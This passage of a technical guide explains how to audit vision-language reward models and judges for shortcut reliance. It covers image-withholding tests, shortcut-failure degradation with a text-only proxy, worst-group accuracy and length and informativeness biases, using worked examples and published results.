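| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95 | 59.96 | 1.11 | 48.83 | 46.31 | Undefined |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21 | 53.32 | 0.53 | 44.76 | 42.63 | Undefined |

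On MLLM-as-a-Judge, Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-1.5-13B have almost the same image reliance score (2.82 and 2.89 points). But without the image, Llama keeps 82% of its above-chance accuracy, while LLaVA keeps only 53%. A share above 100% means the judge did better without the image.

The formula does not work when accuracy with the image is at or below chance. For LLaVA-1.5-13B on VL-RewardBench, it would give a meaningless value of 1.41. Scores below 50% are probably due to how the pairs were selected. VL-RewardBench contains only pairs on which several smaller models made errors, including 7B versions of the same LLaVA models. This selection may also explain why GPT-4o retains less on this benchmark, since it would tend to remove pairs that can be judged correctly from a simple text cue.

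The share is also less precise than the accuracies used to calculate it. On BLINK, the 95% interval for the uncorrected ratio was 0.78 to 0.88, while the interval for the corrected share was 0.09 to 0.45. Gemini's share of 0.59 on VL-RewardBench is a 3.71-point margin over chance divided by a 6.25-point margin, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An auditor should report the share with an interval, which can be estimated by repeatedly resampling the test pairs and recalculating both accuracies.

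Random label errors change the image reliance score but not the retained share. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random, a true accuracy of a is measured as e + a(1 − 2e). The image reliance score and the margin over chance both shrink by the factor 1 − 2e, which cancels in the ratio. With 10% of labels wrong at random, a true image reliance score of 3.2 points would be measured as about 2.6. Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand. Non-random errors do affect the share. For example, annotators who barely look at the picture and pick the fuller answer would produce labels that are easier to predict from text.

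### What a small average can hide

The image reliance score is a difference between two average accuracies, so verdicts that the image corrects cancel out verdicts that it makes wrong. GPT-4o's score of 0.99 points on 7,756 pairs is a net gain of about 77 correct verdicts. The image might have corrected 77 verdicts and changed no others, or it might have corrected 2,679 and made 2,602 wrong. Both cases would give the same two accuracies, so the share of verdicts that changed could be anywhere from 1% to 68%.

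The auditor should therefore save both verdicts for every pair and count how many changed in each direction. If the judge's output is partly random, some verdicts will change by chance, so the auditor should also run the judge twice with the image and use the number of changes between those runs as a baseline.

The number of changed verdicts also determines how precise the score is. If 20% of verdicts change, the standard error of the image reliance score is about 0.5 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 1.3 points on VL-RewardBench. GPT-4o's score would then be about two standard errors above zero on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and LLaVA-OneVision's score of −0.13 points would be indistinguishable from zero.

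An average over different kinds of pairs can also mislead. When Zou and colleagues divided MLLM-as-a-Judge by the source of the questions, the image had little effect on accuracy for most sources and lowered it for some. But the image consistently raised accuracy on pairs where the more informative answer was wrong. This suggests that the judges do use the image to some extent, mostly on pairs that the text would lead them to get wrong.

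Accuracy can also miss changes in the scores. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) defines a failure of visual grounding as above-chance accuracy from a judge whose distribution of scores is about the same with and without the images. Comparing score distributions is a stricter test than comparing accuracy, and it is easy to do for a reward model because its output is already a number. If removing the image reduces the chosen response's lead from 2.0 to 0.1, the pair still counts as correct, although most of the lead came from the image. The lost margin could matter in best-of-n selection, where a response must outscore many others.

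A judge with a low image reliance score may be unable to interpret the picture, or it may interpret it correctly but give it little weight. To separate these possibilities, Zou and colleagues asked judges to answer the questions directly. In one example, a model judged two answers that disagreed about the name of a park, and it picked the one that gave a name supposedly inscribed on a bench. When asked directly for the park's name, the same model replied that the image didn't show it. The researchers describe this pattern as common, but they support the claim with examples rather than a count.

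### Missing and mismatched inputs

A missing image is an unusual input. A judge that has always received images with questions about them may invent the missing image's contents, refuse to answer, or rely on the text more than it normally would. Its accuracy without the image may therefore not reflect how it uses the text when the image is present.

The result also depends on how the image is removed. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, on geometry problems before any further training. It answered 17.5% correctly with the diagram, 9.0% with a grey picture in its place and 6.8% with no picture. Since chance is zero for free-form answers, the share of accuracy retained is 0.51 with the grey picture and 0.39 with no picture. In a different test, which asked the model to find a point on a plot, a grey picture reduced accuracy to zero because the model gave stock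 answers that were never among the correct ones. An audit report should specify what the model received in place of the image.

Supplying the wrong image is a useful check. Kumar and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on a sample from Multimodal RewardBench 2, whose prompts and responses can both contain images. They gave the model each pair of responses with its own images, images from another example, or a blank grey square. Accuracy fell close to chance with either replacement. They also measured how often the verdict reversed, as it should, when they swapped the two responses. It reversed most often with the right images and least often with the wrong ones. Their explanation is that a model given a blank image may hallucinate details that happen to fit the responses, while a model given the wrong image describes it accurately and then judges that neither response matches.

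Differences between the tasks may explain why this near-total dependence on the image seems to conflict with the results from Zou and colleagues. Half of the sample came from image editing, where the responses are pictures, so a judge without them has hardly anything to compare. The other half came from multimodal reasoning, where the judge scored only 55.1% with the right images and the same prompt format, so its accuracy could fall only slightly before reaching chance.

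Results for GPT-4o may not apply to newer judges. On the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Kumar and colleagues list scores of 51.9% for GPT-4o, 70.2% for GPT-5 and 79.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. The judges saw the images in these tests, so the scores do not measure how much the newer judges depend on the images. An auditor would have to repeat the withholding test on each newer judge.

### Removing the question from a text reward model

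Text reward models can fail in a similar way, by scoring a response without regard to the question. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question from the input to reward models for mathematics. Unlike the preference-trained models described earlier, these models are trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, but best-of-n selection uses their scores in the same way. The table gives the average accuracy of the selected solutions on four sets of maths problems.

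| Reward model and number of solutions | No selection | Right question | No question | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B parameters, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B parameters, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

Accuracy without selection is the appropriate baseline here, as 50% was for pairs. In the first row, removing the question lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, but the reward model had added only 2.1 points over that baseline, so it keeps 1.7 / 2.1, or 0.81, of its gain. In the second row, the share is 7.4 / 10.4, or 0.71. Both reward models therefore keep most of their usefulness without the question, though not quite as much as the raw scores suggest.

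Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is consistent and complete, and that earlier work overstated the role of understanding the problem. The results with the wrong question complicate this conclusion, because the models' scores evidently depend on the question when it is present. A reward model that ignored the question would pick the same solutions whichever question it received, but the Llama model did slightly worse than no selection when given another problem's question. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed one Skywork model's scores more than removing the question did.

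One likely reason they can manage without it is that a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, and any arithmetic error is visible in the solution itself. This is legitimate evidence of the kind discussed above, but it is limited, because a correct solution to a misread problem would look just as good.

An auditor learns more about how a model uses part of the input by testing it with that part correct, missing and wrong than by testing only two of these conditions. If accuracy is about the same in all three, the model does not use that part. If accuracy holds up when the part is missing but falls when it is wrong, the model uses it but can replace it with other evidence. If accuracy falls in both cases, the part is necessary for good accuracy on that test.

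The same three conditions can be applied to reward models that score generated images, by removing the text prompt or swapping it for another. The images alone can provide a shortcut, because the two responses are different images. A model that preferred the sharper or more attractive one could score well without comparing either with the prompt. But some accuracy without the prompt is legitimate. The text-to-image criteria that Kumar and colleagues gave their judge include technical and aesthetic quality as well as faithfulness to the prompt, and a judge can assess the first two from the images.

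### Removing images from preference training and reinforcement learning

Developers sometimes train a vision-language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), derives a reward from the model's own probabilities. For a response y to question q about image m, the reward is β log[π(y | m, q) / π_ref(y | m, q)] plus a term that is the same for both responses in the pair. Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed copy from before training and β is a constant. The image is an input to this reward, but training can raise the chosen response's reward relative to the rejected one's without using the image.

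Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. On MMHalBench, a hallucination test that GPT-4 scores from 0 to 6, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. Wang and colleagues call this problem "unconditional preference", meaning that the model learns which response to prefer regardless of the image.

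The researchers also added training pairs in which the question and response stayed the same and the original image was preferred over a randomly cropped version of it. The MMHalBench score was 2.11 before preference training, 2.28 after ordinary DPO and 2.96 with the new method, which suggests that the model could learn more from the images than it did with ordinary DPO. The method also included a term to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely, so the extra image pairs may not account for the whole gain. The comparison without images covers one small model and one benchmark, but it agrees with what Li and colleagues found for separate reward models.

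Ye and colleagues removed images during reinforcement learning that used a program, not a reward model, to check each answer. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with and without diagrams, then tested it with the real diagrams. Training with diagrams raised accuracy by 23.8 percentage points, and training with no image raised it by 13.7, or 57% of that gain. For a larger model with seven billion parameters, training on grey pictures produced 78% of the gain.

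These models still needed images at test time. When tested without the diagrams, no version of the 3B model improved by more than five points over the original. Training had apparently made the models better at answering questions with a diagram, even when the training data included no diagrams. A high image reliance score therefore doesn't prove that a model learned from the images in its training data. To establish that, an auditor has to train a second model without the images and compare the two on the same test, with the images present.

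## Splitting the test set by the mistakes of a text-only model

The withholding tests show that text alone predicts most of the labels and that a reward model trained with images can perform adequately without them. They do not show how the model behaves when the image is present but the text favors the wrong response. Li and colleagues measure this with shortcut-failure degradation (SFD), which compares the model's accuracy on test pairs that a text-only reward model ranks correctly with its accuracy on pairs that the text-only model ranks incorrectly.

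### The procedure

The text-only model is the shortcut proxy. The model under audit, which receives the images, is the full model.

1. Train the proxy from the same starting weights as the full model, on the same preference pairs, with the images removed.
2. Run the proxy, still without images, on a test set from another source.
3. Put the pairs that the proxy ranks correctly in a success group and the rest in a failure group. Ties go in the failure group, because a correct ranking requires the chosen response to score strictly higher.
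4. Run the full model on the same pairs with their images, and calculate its accuracy in each group.
5. Subtract:

SFD = accuracy on the success group − accuracy on the failure group

Here is an invented example with 400 pairs.

| | Proxy right | Proxy wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model right | 187 | 81 | 268 |
| Full model wrong | 33 | 99 | 132 |
| Total | 220 | 180 | 400 |

The full model correctly answers 187 of 220 items (85%) in the success group and 81 of 180 (45%) in the failure group. SFD is therefore 40 points, and overall accuracy is 67%.

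The row and column totals alone do not determine SFD. With the same totals, it could be anything from −60 to 73 points, and it would be zero if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. The auditor therefore has to save both models' verdicts on every pair.

The standard error in this example is √(0.85 × 0.15/220 + 0.45 × 0.55/180), or 4.4 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 31 to 49. That interval treats the two groups as fixed. A second proxy, trained on the same pairs in a different order, would get a somewhat different set of test examples wrong, so training several proxies helps to check how much the result varies.

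SFD measures agreement between the two models. A pair has only two possible rankings, so the full model is right on a proxy failure exactly when the two models disagree. In the example, they disagree on 15% of the success group and 45% of the failure group, so SFD is 100 − 15 − 45 = 40. Two models that always agreed would have an SFD of 100, and a full model that guessed at random would have an SFD of about zero. A low SFD is therefore a good sign only if overall accuracy is high.

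### Results on six transfers

Li and colleagues trained on each of three datasets and tested on the other two, which gives six transfers. Across these, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

These numbers are easier to interpret when converted to the full model's accuracy on the failure group, which is A − p × SFD, where A is the full model's overall accuracy and p is the share of pairs the proxy ranks correctly. In a transfer with the average out-of-distribution accuracy of 68.1%, an SFD of 39.5 and a proxy that is right on 60% of pairs, the full model would score 83.9% on the success group and 44.4% on the failure group. Its accuracy on the failure group stays below 50% for any proxy accuracy above 46%. So in a typical transfer, the full model probably did no better than chance on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong. This estimate uses averages, so individual transfers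 will differ.

Li and colleagues conclude that text-only shortcuts dominate the full models' scoring. The gaps are large enough to make substantial reliance on text likely, but some gap is likely even without it, because two models tend to fail together on mislabelled or difficult pairs. SFD also does not estimate how much accuracy the model would gain without the shortcut.

The highest SFD is four times the lowest, so an audit should report each transfer separately. Comparing SFD between training sets also needs care, because each set has its own proxy, and two proxies will split the same test pairs differently. A difference in SFD could then come from the reward models or from how the test pairs were grouped. Two models trained on the same data can share one proxy, which avoids this problem.

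### What the score correlation adds

Li and colleagues also plotted the full model's scores against the text-only model's scores for two of the six transfers and found that the scores were correlated. SFD depends only on whether each ranking is right, so a pair that the text-only model gets wrong by 0.01 counts the same as one it gets wrong by 3. A correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores. If the full model is most confident where the text-only model is most confident, the text is probably contributing to the full model's scores even on pairs that both models rank correctly.

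A correlation also requires no preference labels, so the auditor can compute it on responses that nobody has rated, including the outputs of a language model during training. Wrong labels also cannot inflate it.

Correlating raw scores can be misleading, however, because each prompt's general level of scores is arbitrary, and two models may share those levels without agreeing on any ranking. Suppose the full model scores responses A and B at 5 and 4 on one prompt, and at 1 and 2 on another. The text-only model scores them at 4 and 5 on the first prompt, and at 2 and 1 on the second. The correlation across all four responses is 0.8, although the models rank both pairs in opposite order. The auditor should instead randomly order the responses within each pair and correlate the score differences, A minus B.

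Even a high correlation between differences does not identify a shortcut, because both models may have learned to penalise responses that contradict themselves, which is a legitimate use of text. The correlation is best used as a label-independent check on SFD.

### Why the proxy shares the full model's weights and data

The two models differ in more than the image if they start from different weights. Two language models trained on the same data can pick up different cues, as BERT and RoBERTa did. A proxy built from an unrelated model might fail on pairs where the full model's own shortcut works, and we would then learn little about the full model from the resulting groups. Li and colleagues also kept the training settings constant, so that the images were the only planned difference.

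Because both models start from the same weights, they lack the same knowledge from earlier training and may make the same mistakes for that reason. An auditor with enough computing power could train a second proxy from an unrelated model. If the gap is about as large with that proxy, shared starting weights are unlikely to explain it.

The proxy's training data matters because length correlates with preference in opposite directions in POVID and RLHF-V. A proxy trained on POVID could therefore sort the pairs by the reverse of the length cue that an RLHF-V reward model had learned.

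This requirement limits who can use SFD, because many developers release a reward model without its training data. An auditor without that data can instead sort the pairs by the reward model's own verdicts when the images are withheld. The gap then describes how often adding the image changes the verdict, much like the counts of changed verdicts suggested for judges. This method needs fewer resources, but the model's behaviour when an expected image is missing will affect which pairs fall into each group.

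### Why the test pairs come from another dataset

On POVID's own test set of 400 pairs, the text-only model was 99.5% accurate. Its failure group therefore has only two pairs, on which the full model's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The full model ranked all 400 pairs correctly, so its in-distribution SFD is zero, even though the same model did no better than guessing on RLHF-V.

The other two datasets are less extreme. A text-only accuracy of 85.5% on RLHF-V leaves 58 failures out of 400, and the proportion for VLFeedback is similar. An auditor could calculate SFD with 58 failed pairs, although the accuracy on that group would have a standard error of up to 6.6 points. But the proxy has learned the textual cues that work in that dataset, so the pairs it still gets wrong are likely to include many exceptions and labelling errors. In another dataset, those cues may be absent or reversed,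 and ordinary pairs can end up in the failure group.

Earlier research used the in-distribution version for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) divided test sets into "Easy" examples, which a model classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "Hard" examples, which it did not. Most of the success of models that received both sentences came from the Easy examples. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) used the same split alongside tests on other datasets, and found that the cross-dataset tests were less affected by cues in the hypothesis but not free of them. SFD combines the two approaches by applying the split to the other dataset.

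Some test datasets are closer to the training data than others. VLFeedback takes some of its instructions from LLaVA, and POVID takes its instructions from LLaVA-Instruct-150k, while RLHF-V uses a different source, UniMM-Chat. Testing a model trained on VLFeedback may therefore be closer to an in-distribution test with POVID than with RLHF-V. An auditor should check where a test set's prompts and images came from before choosing it.

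### Proxies that receive other parts of the input

Li and colleagues suggest that the same approach could work for other shortcuts with a different proxy, such as one that receives only the image. This fails at the third step for a reward model that scores responses to a single image, because the proxy receives the same input for both responses and every pair is a tie. The success group is then empty, so SFD is undefined. An image-only proxy makes sense when the two candidates are images.

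Detecting over-reliance on the image requires a proxy model that receives the image and the response but not the question. Such a proxy can learn to favour any response that names objects in the picture. If the full model does well where this proxy succeeds and badly where the proxy fails, the full model may be rewarding responses that are true of the picture, whether or not they answer the question.

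A proxy that receives only the response can learn style and length, but it cannot compare the response with the question. A text-only proxy receives both, so some of its successes may reflect relevance, which is a legitimate sign of quality. Running both proxies partly separates the effect of relevance from that of style and length. If SFD is large with the response-only proxy, relevance to the question is less likely to explain it, but factual errors that a reader could spot in the response alone could still explain it.

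A proxy could also receive only the beginning of each response. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained text reward models on responses cut to a fraction of their length and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Cutting responses to 50% or 40% of their tokens made little difference to accuracy, and cutting them to 33% or 25% reduced it slightly. The opening of a response therefore carries most of the signal in those datasets, but that signal may not be a shortcut, because a wrong answer is often wrong from the first sentence. A proxy is useful for finding shortcuts only if it lacks something that a fair judgement requires. In vision-language tasks, a fair judgement usually requires the image, but it often doesn't require the second half of a response.

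### Worst-group accuracy

Li and colleagues compare SFD with worst-group accuracy, an established measure of robustness. It is the lowest accuracy on any group when the test set is divided into groups. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) formed one group for each combination of label and suspected cue. Their Waterbirds dataset has four groups because it places photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. Most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images were waterbirds on land.

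A standard image classifier was right on 97.3% of the test images, but on only 60.0% of those in the group where it did worst. It had classified nearly all the training images in every group correctly, so measuring group accuracy on the training data would not have revealed the problem.

Sagawa and colleagues also used the groups in training. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest average loss of any group instead of the average loss over all examples. It worked well only with strong regularisation (constraints that stop a model from fitting its training data perfectly). Without it, the training loss was close to zero in every group, so there was almost nothing left to minimise.

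Preference pairs need only two groups for each cue, one where the cue favours the chosen response and one where it favours the rejected response, because the order of the two responses is arbitrary. SFD uses the proxy's preference instead of a named cue, and the failure group replaces the worst group.

SFD and worst-group accuracy can disagree because SFD measures only the gap between the two groups. A model with 95% accuracy on the success group and 60% on the failure group has an SFD of 35 points. Another with 55% and 50% has an SFD of 5 points, yet it is worse in both groups. Reporting both group accuracies along with SFD prevents the second model from looking better.

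### Groups from a first model's errors

Group DRO requires someone to name the cue and label every training example for it. Several methods avoid most of this work by training a first model, using its errors as a rough guide to where the cue fails, and giving the examples it got wrong more weight when training a second model. Li and colleagues also use their text-only proxy to weight training examples, and their weight has the same form as one from this earlier research.

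The weight comes from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), which trained two networks at once and made the first rely on whatever was easiest to learn. The first network's loss for an example is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary training, this multiplies each example's influence by p^q. With q = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.95 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.32 for one with p = 0.1, so training concentrates on examples where the network already gives the correct label a high probability. Each example's weight in training the second network is the first network's share of the two networks' combined loss on it. The weight approaches 1 when the first network's loss is much larger than the second's.

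This approach produces a proxy without removing any part of the input, which could help when the suspected shortcut involves more than one input. Its disadvantage for an audit is that some legitimate evidence could also be easy for the first network to learn. When a text-only proxy succeeds, the auditor at least knows that it did so without the image.

Nam and colleagues also showed why a successful proxy does not prove that the full model uses the same shortcut. They coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit in 99% of the training examples. A network trained to recognise the digit was only 50.3% accurate when colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on unbiased data. But when they trained a network to recognise the colour instead, the correlation did no harm, and accuracy was 99.97%. The correlation reduced accuracy only when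 the cue was easier to learn than the intended feature. SFD tests whether the full model's mistakes follow the cue that the proxy has shown to be available.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) briefly trains a first model without deliberately biasing it, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra copies of those examples. The first model's training is kept short because a fully trained model could fit all its training data and leave no errors. In-distribution SFD on POVID has a similar shortage of errors, but stopping early addresses only memorisation. POVID's text-only model left almost no errors on held-out pairs because the cue itself worked on new examples from the same source.

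Their datasets came with group labels, so Liu and colleagues could check how well the errors matched the group that standard training served worst.

| Dataset and suspected cue | Worst group's share of training data | Worst group's share of the errors | Share of the worst group among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% |
| CelebA (hair colour): gender | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% |
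| MultiNLI (language inference): negation | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments): demographic terms | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% |

In every dataset, the errors included most of the worst group, but most of the errors came from other groups (about 98% on MultiNLI). The third column is a somewhat pessimistic measure because a cue can fail in more than one group. For instance, landbirds on water were also over-represented among the Waterbirds errors. But so were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because waterbirds of any kind were rare in the training data.

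### What the failure group contains

These results call for caution in interpreting SFD's failure group. A text-only proxy can fail because it relied on a misleading cue, or because the text contained no cue and its ranking was effectively random. Half of these random rankings will be correct, and those examples go into the success group.

Suppose a test set has 400 pairs, and a textual cue favours the chosen response in 100, favours the rejected response in 60 and is absent from 240. A proxy that follows the cue and guesses on the rest is right on 220 pairs and wrong on 180. If the full model's accuracy is 95% where the cue is right, 25% where it is wrong and 70% where it is absent, the accuracy gap for this cue is 70 points. The full model is right on 179 of the proxy's 220 successes (81.4%) and 99 of its 180 failures (55.0%), so SFD is only 26.4 points, because it also includes the 240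 pairs without a cue.

An auditor can reduce the dilution by grouping the pairs by the proxy's score difference. If the full model follows the shortcut, its accuracy should be highest where the proxy is right by a wide margin, lower where the margin is narrow in either direction, and lowest where the proxy is wrong by a wide margin. The groups will be smaller than in a two-way split, and a wide margin on unfamiliar data may not always indicate a strong cue.

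The main advantage of SFD is that nobody has to name the shortcut. It covers length, irrelevant detail and any other textual pattern the proxy learned, including patterns that no list of features would contain. Someone still has to decide what to withhold, based on a suspicion about where the shortcut lies. The training methods also depend on some knowledge of the groups. When Liu and colleagues chose their settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% that standard training achieved. They needed group labels to choose good settings, although 119 labelled validation examples were enough on that dataset.

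SFD doesn't identify the shortcut. A gap of 40 points would look the same whether the proxy had learned to prefer short answers, penalise irrelevant detail or detect a particular model's style. To tell which, the auditor has to read pairs from both groups and tabulate their features, as in the first step of the audit. The failure group may also contain shortcuts, since a weak proxy will miss some cues. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* also warns that Hard examples are not necessarily free of artifacts, and adds that the Easy ones include important kinds of inference. Deleting every pair that the proxy gets right would therefore discard useful data without guaranteeing a test free of shortcuts.

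*HypoNLI* (2020) instead sorted language-inference examples by a list of specific text patterns. In its data, 82.7% of the hypotheses containing the word "no" were labeled "contradiction". One of its hard examples describes a man with "no chest hair", but its hypothesis follows from the premise. If a model gets that example wrong, the auditor has a specific cue to investigate, but this method can only find cues already on the list.

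## Splitting the test set by a named feature such as length

An auditor who already suspects a particular feature does not need a proxy model. The auditor labels each test pair shortcut-consistent if the chosen response has more of the feature and shortcut-breaking if the rejected response has more, then subtracts the model's accuracy on the shortcut-breaking pairs from its accuracy on the shortcut-consistent pairs. A negative gap means the model does better when the chosen response has less of the feature. The method works on any reward model or judge the auditor can query, even if its weights and training data are private.

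Pairs in which both responses have the same amount of the feature belong in neither group. A difference of two words between 300-word answers is unlikely to influence the reward model, so it helps to sort the pairs into several bands by the size of the difference. If the gap between the two groups widens as the difference grows, the model is more likely to be responding to the feature or to something closely tied to it.

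### Length bias and informativeness bias

Zou and colleagues define two biases of vision-language judges as differences in accuracy. Length bias is a judge's accuracy on pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer minus its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Informativeness bias is the same difference calculated for more and less informative answers.

Informativeness cannot be measured by counting words, so the researchers had GPT-4o judge it. They started from the criteria in common judging prompts (accuracy, helpfulness, relevance, depth and level of detail) and removed accuracy. They gave GPT-4o the question and both answers without the image, told it to ignore factual correctness, and had it pick the more informative answer, with no ties allowed. GPT-4o therefore could not check the answers against the image, but it could still notice claims that contradict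 general knowledge.

To check GPT-4o's labels, people compared 100 random pairs from each of the two benchmarks under the same instructions. They agreed with GPT-4o on 91% of the pairs from MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94% of those from VL-RewardBench. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.82 and 0.88. This good agreement shows only that people and GPT-4o apply the instructions in much the same way. The instructions are not entirely consistent, because the study defines informativeness as how richly an answer goes beyond a minimal reply, while the labelling prompt also lists conciseness as one of its dimensions. GPT-4o also could not declare a tie, so a pair of equally informative answers still had to go into one group or the other.

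### The results for five judges

The table gives the results on MLLM-as-a-Judge, in percent for the accuracies and percentage points for the gaps.

| Judge | All pairs | More informative answer chosen | Less informative answer chosen | Informativeness gap | Length gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 79.9 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 65.3 | 82.2 | 29.3 | 52.9 | 26.7 |
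| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4 | 80.4 | 33.3 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2 | 68.6 | 39.1 | 29.5 | 19.3 |

GPT-4o and Gemini have almost the same overall accuracy, but they are 13 points apart on the breaking pairs. All five judges do worse than a coin flip on those pairs. With about 2,480 breaking pairs, GPT-4o's 26.3% has a standard error of about one point, so chance can't explain it. (The true error is probably a little larger, because some pairs share a question. An auditor can allow for this by resampling whole questions instead of single pairs.)

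Labelling errors could distort the gap in either direction. If 9% of the informativeness labels were wrong at random, about a fifth of the breaking group would be consistent pairs, and GPT-4o's true gap would be about 78 points instead of 59. But GPT-4o both supplied the labels and served as a judge. If it favours a certain kind of answer in both roles, its labels and verdicts will agree too often and its gap will be too large. This problem is less likely to affect the other four judges, and their gaps are also large.

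Zou and colleagues call the breaking group "correctness-driven" because they assume that annotators who chose the less informative answer did so for its accuracy. This is often a reasonable guess, but some annotators may have just wanted a short answer. Informativeness is not a pure shortcut, since the judging prompt asks for depth and detail. The bias lies in giving it more weight than the annotators did. GPT-4o picked the more informative answer in about 82% of all pairs, compared with 68% for the annotators. By the same calculation, Phi-4 picked it in about 66%, so its gap of 29.5 points is not evidence that it favors informative answers too much. It chose them about as often as the annotators did, but frequently in pairs where the annotators preferred the other answer.

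### How the mix of pairs sets the overall accuracy

Overall accuracy is an average of the two group accuracies, weighted by the size of each group:

overall accuracy = breaking accuracy + (share of consistent pairs) × gap

In the original benchmark, 68% of the pairs are consistent, so GPT-4o's accuracy is 26.3 + 0.68 × 59.0 = 66.4%, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. If half the pairs were consistent, it would score 26.3 + 0.50 × 59.0 = 55.8%, and if only 40% were, it would do no better than guessing. Each 10-point change in the share of consistent pairs changes its accuracy by 5.9 points.

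The mix of test examples can also change which judge scores higher. LLaVA-OneVision trails GPT-4o by about a point on the original benchmark but would lead by about a point on a balanced one (56.9% to 55.8%).

Zou and colleagues regard the balanced figure as closer to a judge's real performance. Balancing has one clear advantage, since a judge that only follows the cue scores exactly 50%. But developers need to know the accuracy on the pairs the judge will be used on, and the share that breaks the shortcut may not be half. If an audit reports the accuracy for each group, readers can calculate the overall accuracy for their own mix of pairs.

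### Image reliance in the two groups

The image reliance score is higher on the breaking pairs than on the consistent pairs for every judge and both benchmarks that Zou and colleagues tested. They also report that the informativeness gap widens when they remove the image, by as much as 18.6 points, and treat this as additional support. The two results are in fact equivalent, because each group's accuracy without the image is its accuracy with the image minus its image reliance score. It follows that

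gap without image − gap with image = image reliance on breaking pairs − image reliance on consistent pairs

The researchers conclude that informativeness draws the judge's attention away from the image, but the data also fit a simpler explanation. A judge that would choose the more informative answer from the text alone is right on the consistent pairs, so the image can help only on the breaking pairs. Even if the judge used the image equally often in both groups, its image reliance score would be higher on the breaking pairs. The result is therefore only weak evidence that informativeness causes the judge to neglect the image.

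### Reading the gap as a rate of following the cue

A simple model turns the two accuracies into more meaningful quantities. Suppose that a judge follows the cue on a share s of pairs, whatever else the answers contain, and is right with probability q on the rest. On consistent pairs, following the cue always gives the right verdict, and on breaking pairs it always gives the wrong one:

consistent accuracy = s + (1 − s)q

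breaking accuracy = (1 − s)q

The gap between the two accuracies is s, the share of pairs on which the judge follows the cue. On this reading, GPT-4o decides 59% of the pairs by informativeness (s = 0.59) and gets about 64% of the others right (q = 0.263 / 0.41 ≈ 0.64).

For the other judges, q is 0.66 (Gemini), 0.63 (LLaVA-OneVision), 0.62 (Llama) and 0.55 (Phi-4). Phi-4 has the smallest gap of the five, but it is barely better than guessing when it doesn't follow the cue. A small gap is therefore a reason to prefer a judge only if q is also high.

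The model assumes that the labels are correct, that s and q are the same in both groups, and that the cue has no effect on the judge's verdict when the judge isn't following it. The assumption about q is doubtful because the consistent pairs may be easier, in which case part of the gap comes from the difference in difficulty.

An auditor can estimate how often GPT-4o follows the cue without comparing the groups, by using only the breaking pairs. GPT-4o is right on about 26.3% of these pairs. If it is right at least half the time when it does not follow the cue, it must follow the cue on at least 47% of them, because (1 − 0.47) × 0.5 is about 0.263. If it is always right when it does not follow the cue, the share is 74%.

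A judge might also weigh content and informativeness together on every pair instead of switching between them. Suppose the two add up on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), as they would in a Bradley-Terry model. Then content contributes a and the cue contributes b, with the cue's contribution positive on consistent pairs and negative on breaking ones:

a + b = ln(0.853 / 0.147) = 1.76

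a − b = ln(0.263 / 0.737) = −1.03

Solving these gives a = 0.36 and b = 1.39, so the cue has almost four times the weight of everything else that separates the chosen answer from the rejected one. Without the cue's contribution, accuracy would be 59%, compared with 64% in the switching model. Both models fit the two group accuracies perfectly, so we cannot tell from them which model is closer to the truth. An auditor should therefore present s and q as one interpretation of the gap, not as measurements of how the judge works.

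### Correlated features: length and informativeness

More informative answers are usually longer, so a judge that responds only to length or only to informativeness will show a gap when the test set is split by either feature. Here is an invented benchmark of 1,000 pairs.

| | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| More informative answer chosen | 570 | 110 |
| Less informative answer chosen | 80 | 240 |

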